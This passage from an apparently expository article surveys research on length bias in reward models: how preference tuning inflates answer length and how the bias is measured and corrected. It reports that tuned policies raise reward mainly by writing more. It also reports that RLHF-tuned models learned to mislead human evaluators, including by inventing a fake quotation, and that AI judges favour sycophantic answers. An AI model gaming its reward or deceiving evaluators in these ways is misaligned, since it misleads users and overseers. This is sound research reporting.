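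Singhal and colleagues infer that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, may have a disproportionate effect on training. When they removed the pairs near zero and trained on the rest, the overall pattern stayed much the same. They suspect that models rely on length when they can't learn clearer features from most of the data. WebGPT fits this explanation, since the reward model trained on it agreed with only 61.5% of held-out labels, about six percentage points more than a rule that always picks the longer answer. On RLCD, where the pattern was weaker, the gap was about 17 points.

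The confident mistakes suggest, but do not prove, that length affects these models' scores more than correctness does. In the worked example with b = 0.49 and a = 0.90, the largest score differences all occur in pairs whose longer answer is also more correct. When an annotator chooses the shorter answer in one of these pairs, the model is confidently wrong and seems to be relying on length, although correctness accounts for most of the score difference. Also, "wrong" means only that the model's preference differed from the label, and some labels must have been mistakes. Random label errors can themselves increase a model's reliance on length.

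The pattern held across the whole range of confidence, which strengthens the evidence. In the worked example, it would break down in the middle of that range, where the model mildly favours short correct answers. A model that relied mainly on length would show no such break.

### How little biased data it takes

If a few easy pairs can shape a reward model, a few biased pairs might too. Zhang and colleagues tested this with formatting. From UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, they removed every example with the format they were studying, either bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs of answers that differed only in that format, always labelled the formatted answer as chosen, and trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B.

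The test used 200 new pairs for each format, and the two responses in each pair were again identical except for the formatting. An unbiased model would prefer the formatted version about 50% of the time.

| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Bold version preferred, after adding bold pairs | List version preferred, after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
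| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The unfiltered dataset had 71,600 pairs, so the highest dose was at most about 500. So few were enough because the two answers in each added pair have the same content, which leaves only format to explain the label. The rest of the data had no examples of the format, so it contained no counterexamples.

That makes this close to the easiest case for injecting a bias. Length can't be removed from a dataset in the same way, because nearly every pair has a longer and a shorter answer and so gives some evidence of how much length matters. Adding a few hundred pairs labelled purely by length to ordinary data would probably have less effect. They might still matter if the longer answer is also the more correct one in almost all the other pairs, since those pairs would then give little evidence of whether length or correctness explains the labels.

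### What happens when shorter answers win

In some real data, shorter answers tend to be better. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's judgements of which answer was less harmful. Among answers to the same prompt, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. This is not surprising, since a short refusal is often harmless, but it shows that reward models can learn to favour shorter answers if the labels favour them.

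POVID, a dataset for models that answer questions about images, is a more extreme case. Its rejected answers are standard answers with hallucinations inserted, which are descriptions of things that were not in the picture. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chosen answer is longer in only 31.5% of POVID's pairs, compared with 59.8% in VLFeedback, which an AI judge labelled, and 67.8% in RLHF-V, where people corrected a model's errors.

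Li and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset and tested it on all three. The POVID model was right on 100% of held-out POVID pairs but only 60.0% of VLFeedback pairs and 47.8% of RLHF-V pairs, the last of which is slightly worse than guessing. One might expect these results from a model that had learned to prefer short answers and was then tested on data where the longer answer is usually the preferred one.

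However, brevity cannot be the whole explanation. A rule that always picked the shorter answer would get at most 68.5% on POVID, well short of 100%, and about 32% on RLHF-V, well below the model's 47.8%. Li and colleagues also trained a version without images, and it still reached 99.5% on POVID. Its accuracy stayed high on a test set in which chosen and rejected answers were matched on length. The examples they examined suggest that the inserted hallucinations often add descriptive details irrelevant to the question, and that the models learned to penalise such details without checking them against the image. The researchers do not report whether the POVID model prefers shorter answers when content is equal, so its poor results elsewhere are evidence of shortcuts in general but only weak evidence about length.

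Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) deliberately set length against quality in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. The better answer was always the shorter one in their training set and always the longer one in their test set. They trained LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, as a reward model on the training set and reported a score of 0.0 on the test set, where random guessing scored 0.52. If nearly perfect accuracy was achievable on this test, as it was on most of the tests in the study, the model almost never chose the better answer.

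This resembles the 25% case in the worked example, where correct choices of short answers taught the model to value brevity. However, a score of 0.0 means the tuned model exactly matched the study's baseline, which was not trained on preferences and picked the answer whose words were more predictable to LLaMA-30B. A preference for predictable text may therefore have contributed to the failure, along with the length rule.

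Another method learned a different rule from the same training pairs. It looks inside the language model for a direction that separates good answers from bad ones, and it reached roughly 60% on the test by the same calculation. That is poor but far from zero, which confirms that the pairs alone did not determine what the model learned.

Clymer and colleagues then mixed in examples where the longer answer was better. Even when these made up 10% of the 650 training examples, the model still misjudged the test pairs. In the worked example, that many correctly labelled counterexamples would have been enough, because correctness, unlike length, would then explain every label. But a model with 30 billion parameters can also memorise exceptions. The training loss fell almost to zero, and the researchers suggest that the model may have memorised the counterexamples before it stopped relying on length.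 Training data therefore needs both kinds of pair, but that may not be enough, at least when one kind is rare and the model is large enough to memorise it.

The labels in this experiment were correct, so the model learned to prefer short answers. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which the longer answer is always less correct and the labels come from annotators who often choose it anyway. The 60% case, where the model learns to reward length and penalise correctness, is so far only a calculation. The data would not be hard to collect, since Wu and Aji's crowd workers already rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones.

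## What tuning does with a reward that favours length

A reward model that slightly overvalues length may still rank most pairs sensibly. The flaw matters more in tuning, because tuning shifts the policy towards whatever raises the score, and adding text is one of the easiest ways to raise it.

### How a 55% preference can grow

The factor e^(r/β) from the derivation of DPO shows how far a small bias can move the ideal policy. Suppose that all the answers to a prompt are equally good, that their lengths follow a bell curve, and that people choose an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival 55% of the time. The log-odds of 55% are 0.20, so the reward rises by 0.20 per standard deviation of length. Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential moves its centre and leaves its width alone:

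shift in average length = 0.20 / β standard deviations

With β = 0.1, the ideal policy's average answer is two standard deviations longer than the starting model's average, and longer than about 98% of the starting model's answers. A real policy usually won't get that far, because training stops early and developers cap the length of answers. Tuning can still turn a slight preference for length in individual choices into much longer answers.

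Best-of-N is more limited, since it can only pick from answers the policy already writes. When Singhal and colleagues scored sets of eight answers to the same prompt, their WebGPT reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. If scores and lengths both follow bell curves, the highest-scoring of eight answers would be about one standard deviation longer than a typical answer.

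Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO, can amplify a small bias in another way. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, as Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. If the answers are equally good and their scores differ only by a tiny bonus for length, the division turns that bonus into a full-sized training signal, which would be just as large if the bonus were halved.

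### How much of the gain is length?

Singhal and colleagues tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD. Both the rewards and the answers grew. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, they compared answers of similar length:

1. They scored answers from the starting model and the tuned model with the same reward model.
2. They sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)
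3. Within each bin, they subtracted the starting model's average score from the tuned model's.
4. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers, and divided the result by the total gain in reward.

Suppose every short answer scores 0 and every long answer scores 1, whichever model wrote it. If the starting model writes long answers 20% of the time and the tuned model 80%, the average score rises by 0.6, entirely because the tuned model writes long answers more often. The average score within each length group doesn't change.

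| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after | Total gain in reward | Gain at similar length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 to 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because the tuned answers were so much longer that few bins held answers from both models, and only those bins can be used to measure a difference. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The share not due to length was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack Exchange. The Stack Exchange share is probably higher partly because its starting answers were already near the length limit, so the policy had little room to gain by writing more.

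The method also attributes to length any improvement that comes with longer answers. If longer answers cover more of what the user asked, the within-bin gain excludes the reward for that coverage. The analysis shows that the policies improved their scores mainly by writing more, but it does not show that the extra text was worthless.

### A reward that only measures length

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that ignored content altogether:

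reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The length reward peaks when an answer reaches the target length L, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack Exchange. Tuning still included the KL penalty. On WebGPT, the policy tuned on the length reward beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, and the policy tuned on the learned reward beat it in 58%. The length reward did slightly better on the other two datasets, with 64% against 63% on RLCD and 59% against 58% on Stack Exchange. With 500 test prompts per dataset, differences this small could easily be chance.

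The judge was a set of simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which may favour longer answers, but that can't fully explain the result. The researchers also sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. These were longer than the length-only policy's answers on both RLCD (an average of 117 tokens against 98) and WebGPT, yet they won only 52% of comparisons on RLCD and 48% on WebGPT.

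The KL penalty may account for the difference. Without it, the length-only policy wrote 163 tokens on RLCD and won only 51% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition and other degenerate text, so the policy has to reach the target by being more descriptive. On this view, rewarding length alone produced some real improvement. Even so, the learned reward models hardly did better, although they were trained on thousands of preference pairs.

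### Why DPO lengthens answers too

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still produce much longer answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, where chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The tuned model's answers were about twice as long on average. The same happened with summaries of Reddit posts, where the gap between chosen and rejected summaries was under three tokens. Answers were longest when β was small.

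One explanation lies in the form of DPO's implicit reward. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Apart from the term that depends only on the prompt, the implicit reward of an answer with T tokens is

r(x, y) = β × the sum, from t = 1 to T, of log(π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens))

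The reward sums one term per token, so a longer answer has more terms. Suppose tuning raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01. A 100-token answer then gains β in reward and a 300-token answer gains 3β. If people chose the 300-token answer, the loss falls even though the policy has learned nothing about why they preferred it.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that pairs with a longer chosen answer get inflated rewards and dominate training. This is plausible at the start of training, when every pair has the same weight and the longer answer contributes more terms to the update. Later, the loss gives less weight to pairs that the policy already separates well, which works against the effect.

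Lu and colleagues trained Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which the chosen answer was always longer, and separately on 27,000 in which it was always shorter. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 49.7 before training. It rose to 51.0 after training on the pairs with longer chosen answers and fell to 40.6 after training on the pairs with shorter ones. The score probably fell because, when the rejected answer is always longer, making every token less probable is enough to reduce the loss. When Lu and colleagues calculated the reward from the same number of tokens in each answer, training on the pairs with shorter chosen answers left the average at 49.7.

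The number of tokens can't be the whole explanation, though. *BA-DPO* (2026) applied the same equal-token method to MultiPref, a dataset with human labels, and the answers were longer than with ordinary DPO.

Park and colleagues offer a different explanation. They found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the training pairs, but that length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance on answers written by the tuned policy. They conclude that DPO exploits the implicit reward's errors on unfamiliar answers, much as reinforcement learning exploits errors in a reward model.

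Some of that correlation follows from the arithmetic, however. When the policy writes an answer, the average log ratio of each token is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. Longer answers add up more of these terms, so the implicit reward should tend to rise with length for any policy that has moved from its starting point, even for reasons unrelated to length. Consistent with this, Park and colleagues found the correlation even in policies trained with an explicit length penalty. The doubling in length is therefore firmer evidence of a problem than the correlation.

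### Length growth in current models

Preference tuning can still lengthen answers a great deal. Li, Lou and colleagues tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a reward model, and its answers on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, doubled in length. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model's answers grew by about half after DPO. But *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that DPO shortened the answers of two models, one trained only on example answers and one already tuned as an assistant.

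| Starting model | Tuning method | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO with a reward model | 1,171 | 2,343 | Li, Lou and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | DPO | 1,388 | 2,064 | Tsymboi and colleagues |
| Trained on example answers | DPO | 1,254 | 921 | *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* |
| Already a tuned assistant | DPO | 580 | 533 | *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* |

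Tuning on human labels can also make answers longer. In *BA-DPO*, DPO on MultiPref lengthened answers by 96 tokens, or about a third, at 0.5 billion parameters and by 68 tokens at 8 billion.

The starting model seems to matter. When Lu and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback, Tulu 2's answers grew from 262 to 372 tokens, while Llama 3 8B Instruct's went from 421 to 422. The researchers suggest that Llama's length was stable because Meta had already trained it with RLHF and DPO. That would not explain the longer answers from Qwen3-8B, which had also already been tuned as an assistant, so the data and settings must matter too.

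Two comparisons isolate the effect of the preference labels. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) labelled the same responses in two ways, using GPT-4o's judgements or a simple rule that the larger model's response is better. With DPO, GPT-4o's labels led to answers about 200 characters longer than the rule's labels did. Tsymboi and colleagues compared two reward models in the same GRPO pipeline while building a model for one company's internal applications. On the company's own tasks, answers grew from 259 to 286 tokens with a reward model trained on general preference pairs. When the company's own pairs were mixed in, answers reached 362 tokens and an AI judge rated them slightly lower. The pipeline already included a length penalty, which evidently didn't cancel the bias in the reward.

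Much of the added text seems to be unnecessary. When Li, Lou and colleagues added length control, Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 1,178 tokens, almost exactly their starting length, and scored as well or better. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, found that length control during DPO lowered benchmark scores at that stage, but the model ended up better after later reinforcement learning.

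Reasoning models also produce very long outputs after training on problems with checkable answers, but for a different reason. They are rewarded for correct answers, and extra reasoning can make a correct answer slightly more likely.

### More approval without more correct answers

A wrong answer that has become more convincing is harder to notice than a longer answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether tuning makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They tuned the models with PPO and asked 45 people to judge the outputs, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which model they were judging.

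Tuning raised human approval in all three experiments, but correctness barely changed. On questions that both the starting model and the tuned model got wrong, evaluators accepted the tuned model's outputs far more often.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; reward model trained on Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
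| Questions; reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming; passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After tuning, the question-answering model invented more believable evidence, including a fake quotation full of statistics, and contradicted itself less often. Length was not the focus, but the mechanism is the same, because the model improved on features that win approval rather than on the one people wanted.

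Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much this shows about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never received the story, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. They reran the experiment with the Arena reward model, using full stories and a newer language model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two experiments.

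Wen and colleagues replied in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*. They say that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. This fairly describes some annotation work, but withholding the story makes the experiment a test of what happens when the reward can't detect correctness, which is narrower than their paper's title suggests. The paper's control experiment supports this reading. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

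## How length bias is detected

Developers can test a reward model for length bias before they tune a policy on it. The tests range from counting words to rewriting thousands of answers, and the simplest ones are the easiest to misinterpret.

### Counts and correlations

The crudest test is length heuristic accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the longer answer was preferred. It requires only the labels and a word count, and developers can calculate it for a reward model's choices as well as for people's. But it doesn't account for which answer was better, so there can be a bias even when the longer answer is chosen half the time.

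The pooled correlation uses scores instead of choices. A developer scores many answers to many prompts and calculates how closely the score rises with length across all of them. This mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers, and the two can point in opposite directions. Here is an invented example:

| Prompt | Length in words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 20 | 1.0 |
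| What is the capital of Australia? | 40 | 0.5 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | 60 | 0.0 |
| How do I contest a parking fine? | 200 | 3.0 |
| How do I contest a parking fine? | 220 | 2.5 |
| How do I contest a parking fine? | 240 | 2.0 |

The shortest answer to each prompt has the highest score, so the correlation between length and score within each prompt is −1. Pooling all six answers gives a correlation of 0.84, which looks like a strong preference for length but is positive only because the parking question has both longer answers and higher scores.

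Those higher scores are not meaningful, because scores are comparable only within a prompt. Subtracting 4 from all three parking scores would leave every predicted choice unchanged but would change the pooled correlation from 0.84 to −0.98.

To calculate the within-prompt correlation, a developer samples several answers to each prompt, correlates their scores with their lengths, and averages the correlations over the prompts. The correlations of 0.72 and −0.3 that Singhal and colleagues reported were calculated this way. Within-prompt correlations are more useful than pooled ones for predicting what best-of-N will do, because best-of-N also compares answers to the same prompt.

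The within-prompt correlation doesn't show how large the effect of length is. A reward model that adds 0.001 points per word and one that adds 0.1 points per word can both have a correlation of 1. The correlation also doesn't show whether the longer answers deserved their scores.

Hu and colleagues encountered this second problem when they scored GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. In nine of the ten, the average score rose more from concise to ordinary than from ordinary to detailed. The concise answers may have left out things users needed, in which case their lower scores were justified.

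### Regression with length as a covariate

A regression tries to separate length from quality by including both:

log-odds of choosing A over B = quality difference + c × length difference

The analysis uses the choices made by people or a model, the lengths of the answers and some measure of their quality. It estimates c, the effect of length on those choices when the answers have the same measured quality.

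The estimate of c depends on how well quality is measured. Fradkin and colleagues, who estimated by regression that the longer of two equally accurate answers wins 60% of the time, used accuracy scores from a language model. They had a second model rescore a sample and estimated that the two models would agree on whether accuracy was low, medium or high for 81% of answers. Answers with the same score can therefore differ in accuracy. If the longer ones are usually more accurate, the estimate of c includes some of the effect of accuracy.

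The same kind of regression can correct a leaderboard. AlpacaEval uses a version of GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, which is also a version of GPT-4. Its original win rate was easy to manipulate. The baseline model wins 50% of the time against itself by definition, but telling it to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

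Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fitted this formula to the judge's preferences, for model m, baseline b and instruction x:

P(m beats b) = σ(θ(m) − θ(b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) · γ(x))

- θ is a model's general strength.
- d is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so extra words matter less and less as the gap grows.
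- φ is the weight on length, fitted separately for each model.
- γ(x) is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ is how strongly a model's results depend on that difficulty.

They then removed the length term and averaged over the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of σ(θ(m) − θ(b) + (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) · γ(x))

With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions to be concise or detailed. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena (now Arena) rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for that improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

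Someone could game the correction by cutting a model's poor answers to a few characters and leaving its good ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the truncated set won 3.7% of comparisons but had a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced that to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate.

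They also tried two simpler corrections. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. A length-balanced win rate averages the win rates from two groups of instructions: those where the model's answer was longer than the baseline's and those where it was shorter.

| Measure | Correlation with Arena | Variation between concise, standard and detailed prompts | Points gained by truncating answers |
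|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced figure is easy to game because a length group may contain very few answers. If a model gives only a few long answers and they are its best ones, they still count for half of its score.

### How Arena controls for style

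Arena applies the same idea to human votes. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style features to the Bradley-Terry regression behind its rankings:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A's model − strength of B's model + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄)

The features z₁ to z₄ compare the two answers on length in tokens and on their numbers of Markdown headers, bold passages and lists. For length, the comparison is

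z₁ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the two answers' combined length makes it proportional. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The regression estimates the weights w₁ to w₄ together with the models' strengths, and the style-controlled ranking orders the models by these strengths.

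Length mattered much more than the other three features. With all four controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

Arena still uses style control, according to its *FAQ*, but its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 it made the ordinary Bradley-Terry model the default for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 Arena started counting votes from private chats that it had converted into comparisons. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

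Other leaderboards have since adopted similar controls. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for length, Markdown and loading time, the last because voters may trust faster answers more.

### Does controlling for length remove real quality?

Suppose voters prefer one model's answers about parking fines because they mention the deadline for appeals, which also makes them longer than a rival's. If longer answers tend to win across the data, the regression attributes part of the model's success to length rather than thoroughness, and the model's style-controlled rating falls.

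Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and better. Because nobody assigned the lengths at random, the weight on length includes the value of anything useful that tends to accompany longer answers.

A length-controlled ranking only measures how models compare when they write the same amount, and readers can look at the uncontrolled ranking as well. There is also some evidence that the correction removes more bias than quality, at least for AI judges. Dubois and colleagues used Arena votes as their standard. These votes were not controlled for style, so they still reflected any preference voters had for length. If removing the effect of length from GPT-4's judgements brought them closer to these votes, GPT-4 was probably giving length more weight than the voters did.

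This is a good defence of length control on a leaderboard, where a company could otherwise climb by telling its model to write more. It is a weaker defence of using c to decide how much a reward model should value length, because that decision depends on how much of c comes from words and how much from content, and the regression doesn't separate them.

Matching answers by length does not separate length bias from useful content either. Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. DPO raised the win rates of Tulu 2 models on both tests, but by less on AdapAlpaca, so part of the apparent gain on AlpacaEval was associated with longer answers. Those answers may also have contained more useful information, but a model gets no credit for covering more than a short answer would when the reference answer is just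 as long.

### Rewriting answers to change one feature

A more direct test has the reward model score a counterfactual pair, two responses meant to differ only in length, and takes the difference between the scores as the effect of length. Language models can write these pairs cheaply, but they also change things other than length.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give a way to correct for this. Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, rewrites each answer twice. For an answer that is long to begin with:

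1. A language model rewrites the answer to be short and is told to change nothing else.
2. The language model rewrites the short version to be long again.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the short one's score is subtracted from the long one's.

Answers that start out short are rewritten in the opposite direction. The average of all these differences is the estimated effect of length. The comparison excludes the original answer, so any habit of the rewriter, such as tidying the grammar, affects both versions.

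The researchers tested the method on a feature that should not affect a film review's score, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and corrected the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. When the review was rewritten to start with a vowel again, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would wrongly attribute the two-point difference to the opening vowel. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect, because their scores are the same.

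They ran a similar test for length, with a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model. Length should have little effect on whether a classifier judges a review positive. They selected reviews so that the long ones were increasingly likely to be positive, and estimated the effect of length in three ways. The simple difference in average score between long and short reviews grew as the correlation between length and positive sentiment increased. The estimate from one rewrite stayed small but drifted downwards, and the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

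On several leading reward models, the naive measure, which compares long and short answers across a whole dataset, suggested a much larger effect of length than RATE did. This is a good reason to distrust such measures, including pooled correlations, which work in much the same way. Reber and colleagues go further than the comparison supports when they conclude that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. The result does not explain why policies write so much more when developers tune them on these rewards.

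RATE also assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions of the rewrite, and that they add to the score independently of the feature being tested. Correcting typos fits the first assumption well. Length fits it less well, because a rewriter has to delete material to shorten an answer and invent material to lengthen it. These changes do not cancel out, so the estimate combines the effect of length with the effect of the content added or cut.

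Cutting a long answer and expanding a short one can change the score by different amounts, so Reber and colleagues estimate the effect of length separately for originally long and originally short answers.

### Comparing reward models with people

RATE measures how much a reward model responds to length, but people may respond to it too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared people and models on the same counterfactual pairs. It studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers used the RATE procedure with GPT-4o to produce two answers to each of 100 questions, one with more of the feature than the other. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. The researchers then tested four open reward models and three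 commercial language models acting as judges.

They report two figures for each feature:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the answer with more of the feature.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's preference differs from the human majority's.

The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs and the answer with a list in 89.5%. The high skew toward lists is not necessarily a bias, because people liked lists about as much as the reward models did, and miscalibration for lists was only about 15%. Reward models and people can also disagree when their skews are similar. The reward models chose the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of those pairs because they chose it for different questions.

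Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Even a well-trained reward model could disagree about that often. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of choosing the longer answer in every pair. The majority of three people then chooses it about 65% of the time. A reward model that had learned the 60% exactly would score the longer answer slightly higher every time, so its skew would be 100%. It would disagree with the majority in the other 35% or so of pairs, which would be its miscalibration.

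The results for jargon and vagueness are harder to explain this way. Miscalibration was above 50% for both, whereas a reward model that had learned people's probabilities correctly would agree with the majority more often than not. The commercial models differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

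Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. On the counterfactual pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and 0.36 with a reward model's. The researchers suggest that training magnifies small imbalances in the data.

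The length results do not fully isolate the effect of length. In the paper's example, a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise grows to 41 words, but the longer version also names types of exercise, recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. Someone who prefers it may like the padding, the extra facts or the technical tone. The result for any one model is also imprecise, because a figure near 60% from 100 pairs has a standard error of about five percentage points.

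### Benchmarks that set style against correctness

Another approach is to test whether style can make a reward model choose a wrong answer. RM-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, provides correct and incorrect answers to each prompt in three styles: short, long, and long with Markdown formatting. This design is close to the two-by-two test set described earlier. In the hardest comparisons, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style, so a reward model that relies on length will do badly on them even if it does well when both answers have the same style.

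Most benchmarks do not vary style so systematically. RewardBench 2 (2025) covers skills such as mathematics and safety. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 200 pairs from those two categories and 100 from a dataset about helpfulness. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each chosen answer in a different style with the same facts, then used the pairs to test a method that scores an answer by how well the prompt can be reconstructed from it.

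One method preferred the original to the restyled version up to 87.7% of the time, but did no better than chance at separating chosen answers from rejected ones. A method can therefore resist the influence of style without being able to recognise the better answer, so a benchmark needs to test both abilities.

General accuracy can also hide a bias. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models to penalise vague answers, miscalibration on vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, but the average score on the original RewardBench hardly changed. A developer who looked only at that score would have missed both the problem and the improvement. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) reports a similar weakness in AI judges, whose preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model behaves.

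### Finding biases that nobody has named

All the tests so far require a researcher to suspect length, or some other feature, in advance. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to search preference data for features that nobody has specified. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, apply it to AI judges. It has five steps:

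1. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one answer's embedding from the other's.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that describes each difference using only a few features, here about four out of a possible 32.
3. Another language model reads the five pairs in which a feature is strongest and describes what distinguishes the two answers.
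4. A further model checks the description against 100 other pairs, and the researchers discard it if it doesn't fit.
5. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held fixed.

Wedgwood and colleagues collected new judgements from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs that people had already judged. Of the 32 features, 18 had descriptions that passed the check. One concerned answers that focus on concrete structures and measurable processes instead of flexibility and uncertainty. All three AI judges favoured such answers, while people tended to disfavour them.

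The method also identified length as a factor without having it specified in advance. In a separate set of academic questions and comments from Reddit, many of the features reflected wordiness and formality. People tended to prefer concise, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal ones.

The features that people can understand explain only part of the judges' behaviour. These 32 features predicted a judge's choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66 (guessing scores 0.5), depending on the judge. Another 32 features, taken from a network trained to predict the choices, scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of them had a description that passed the check.

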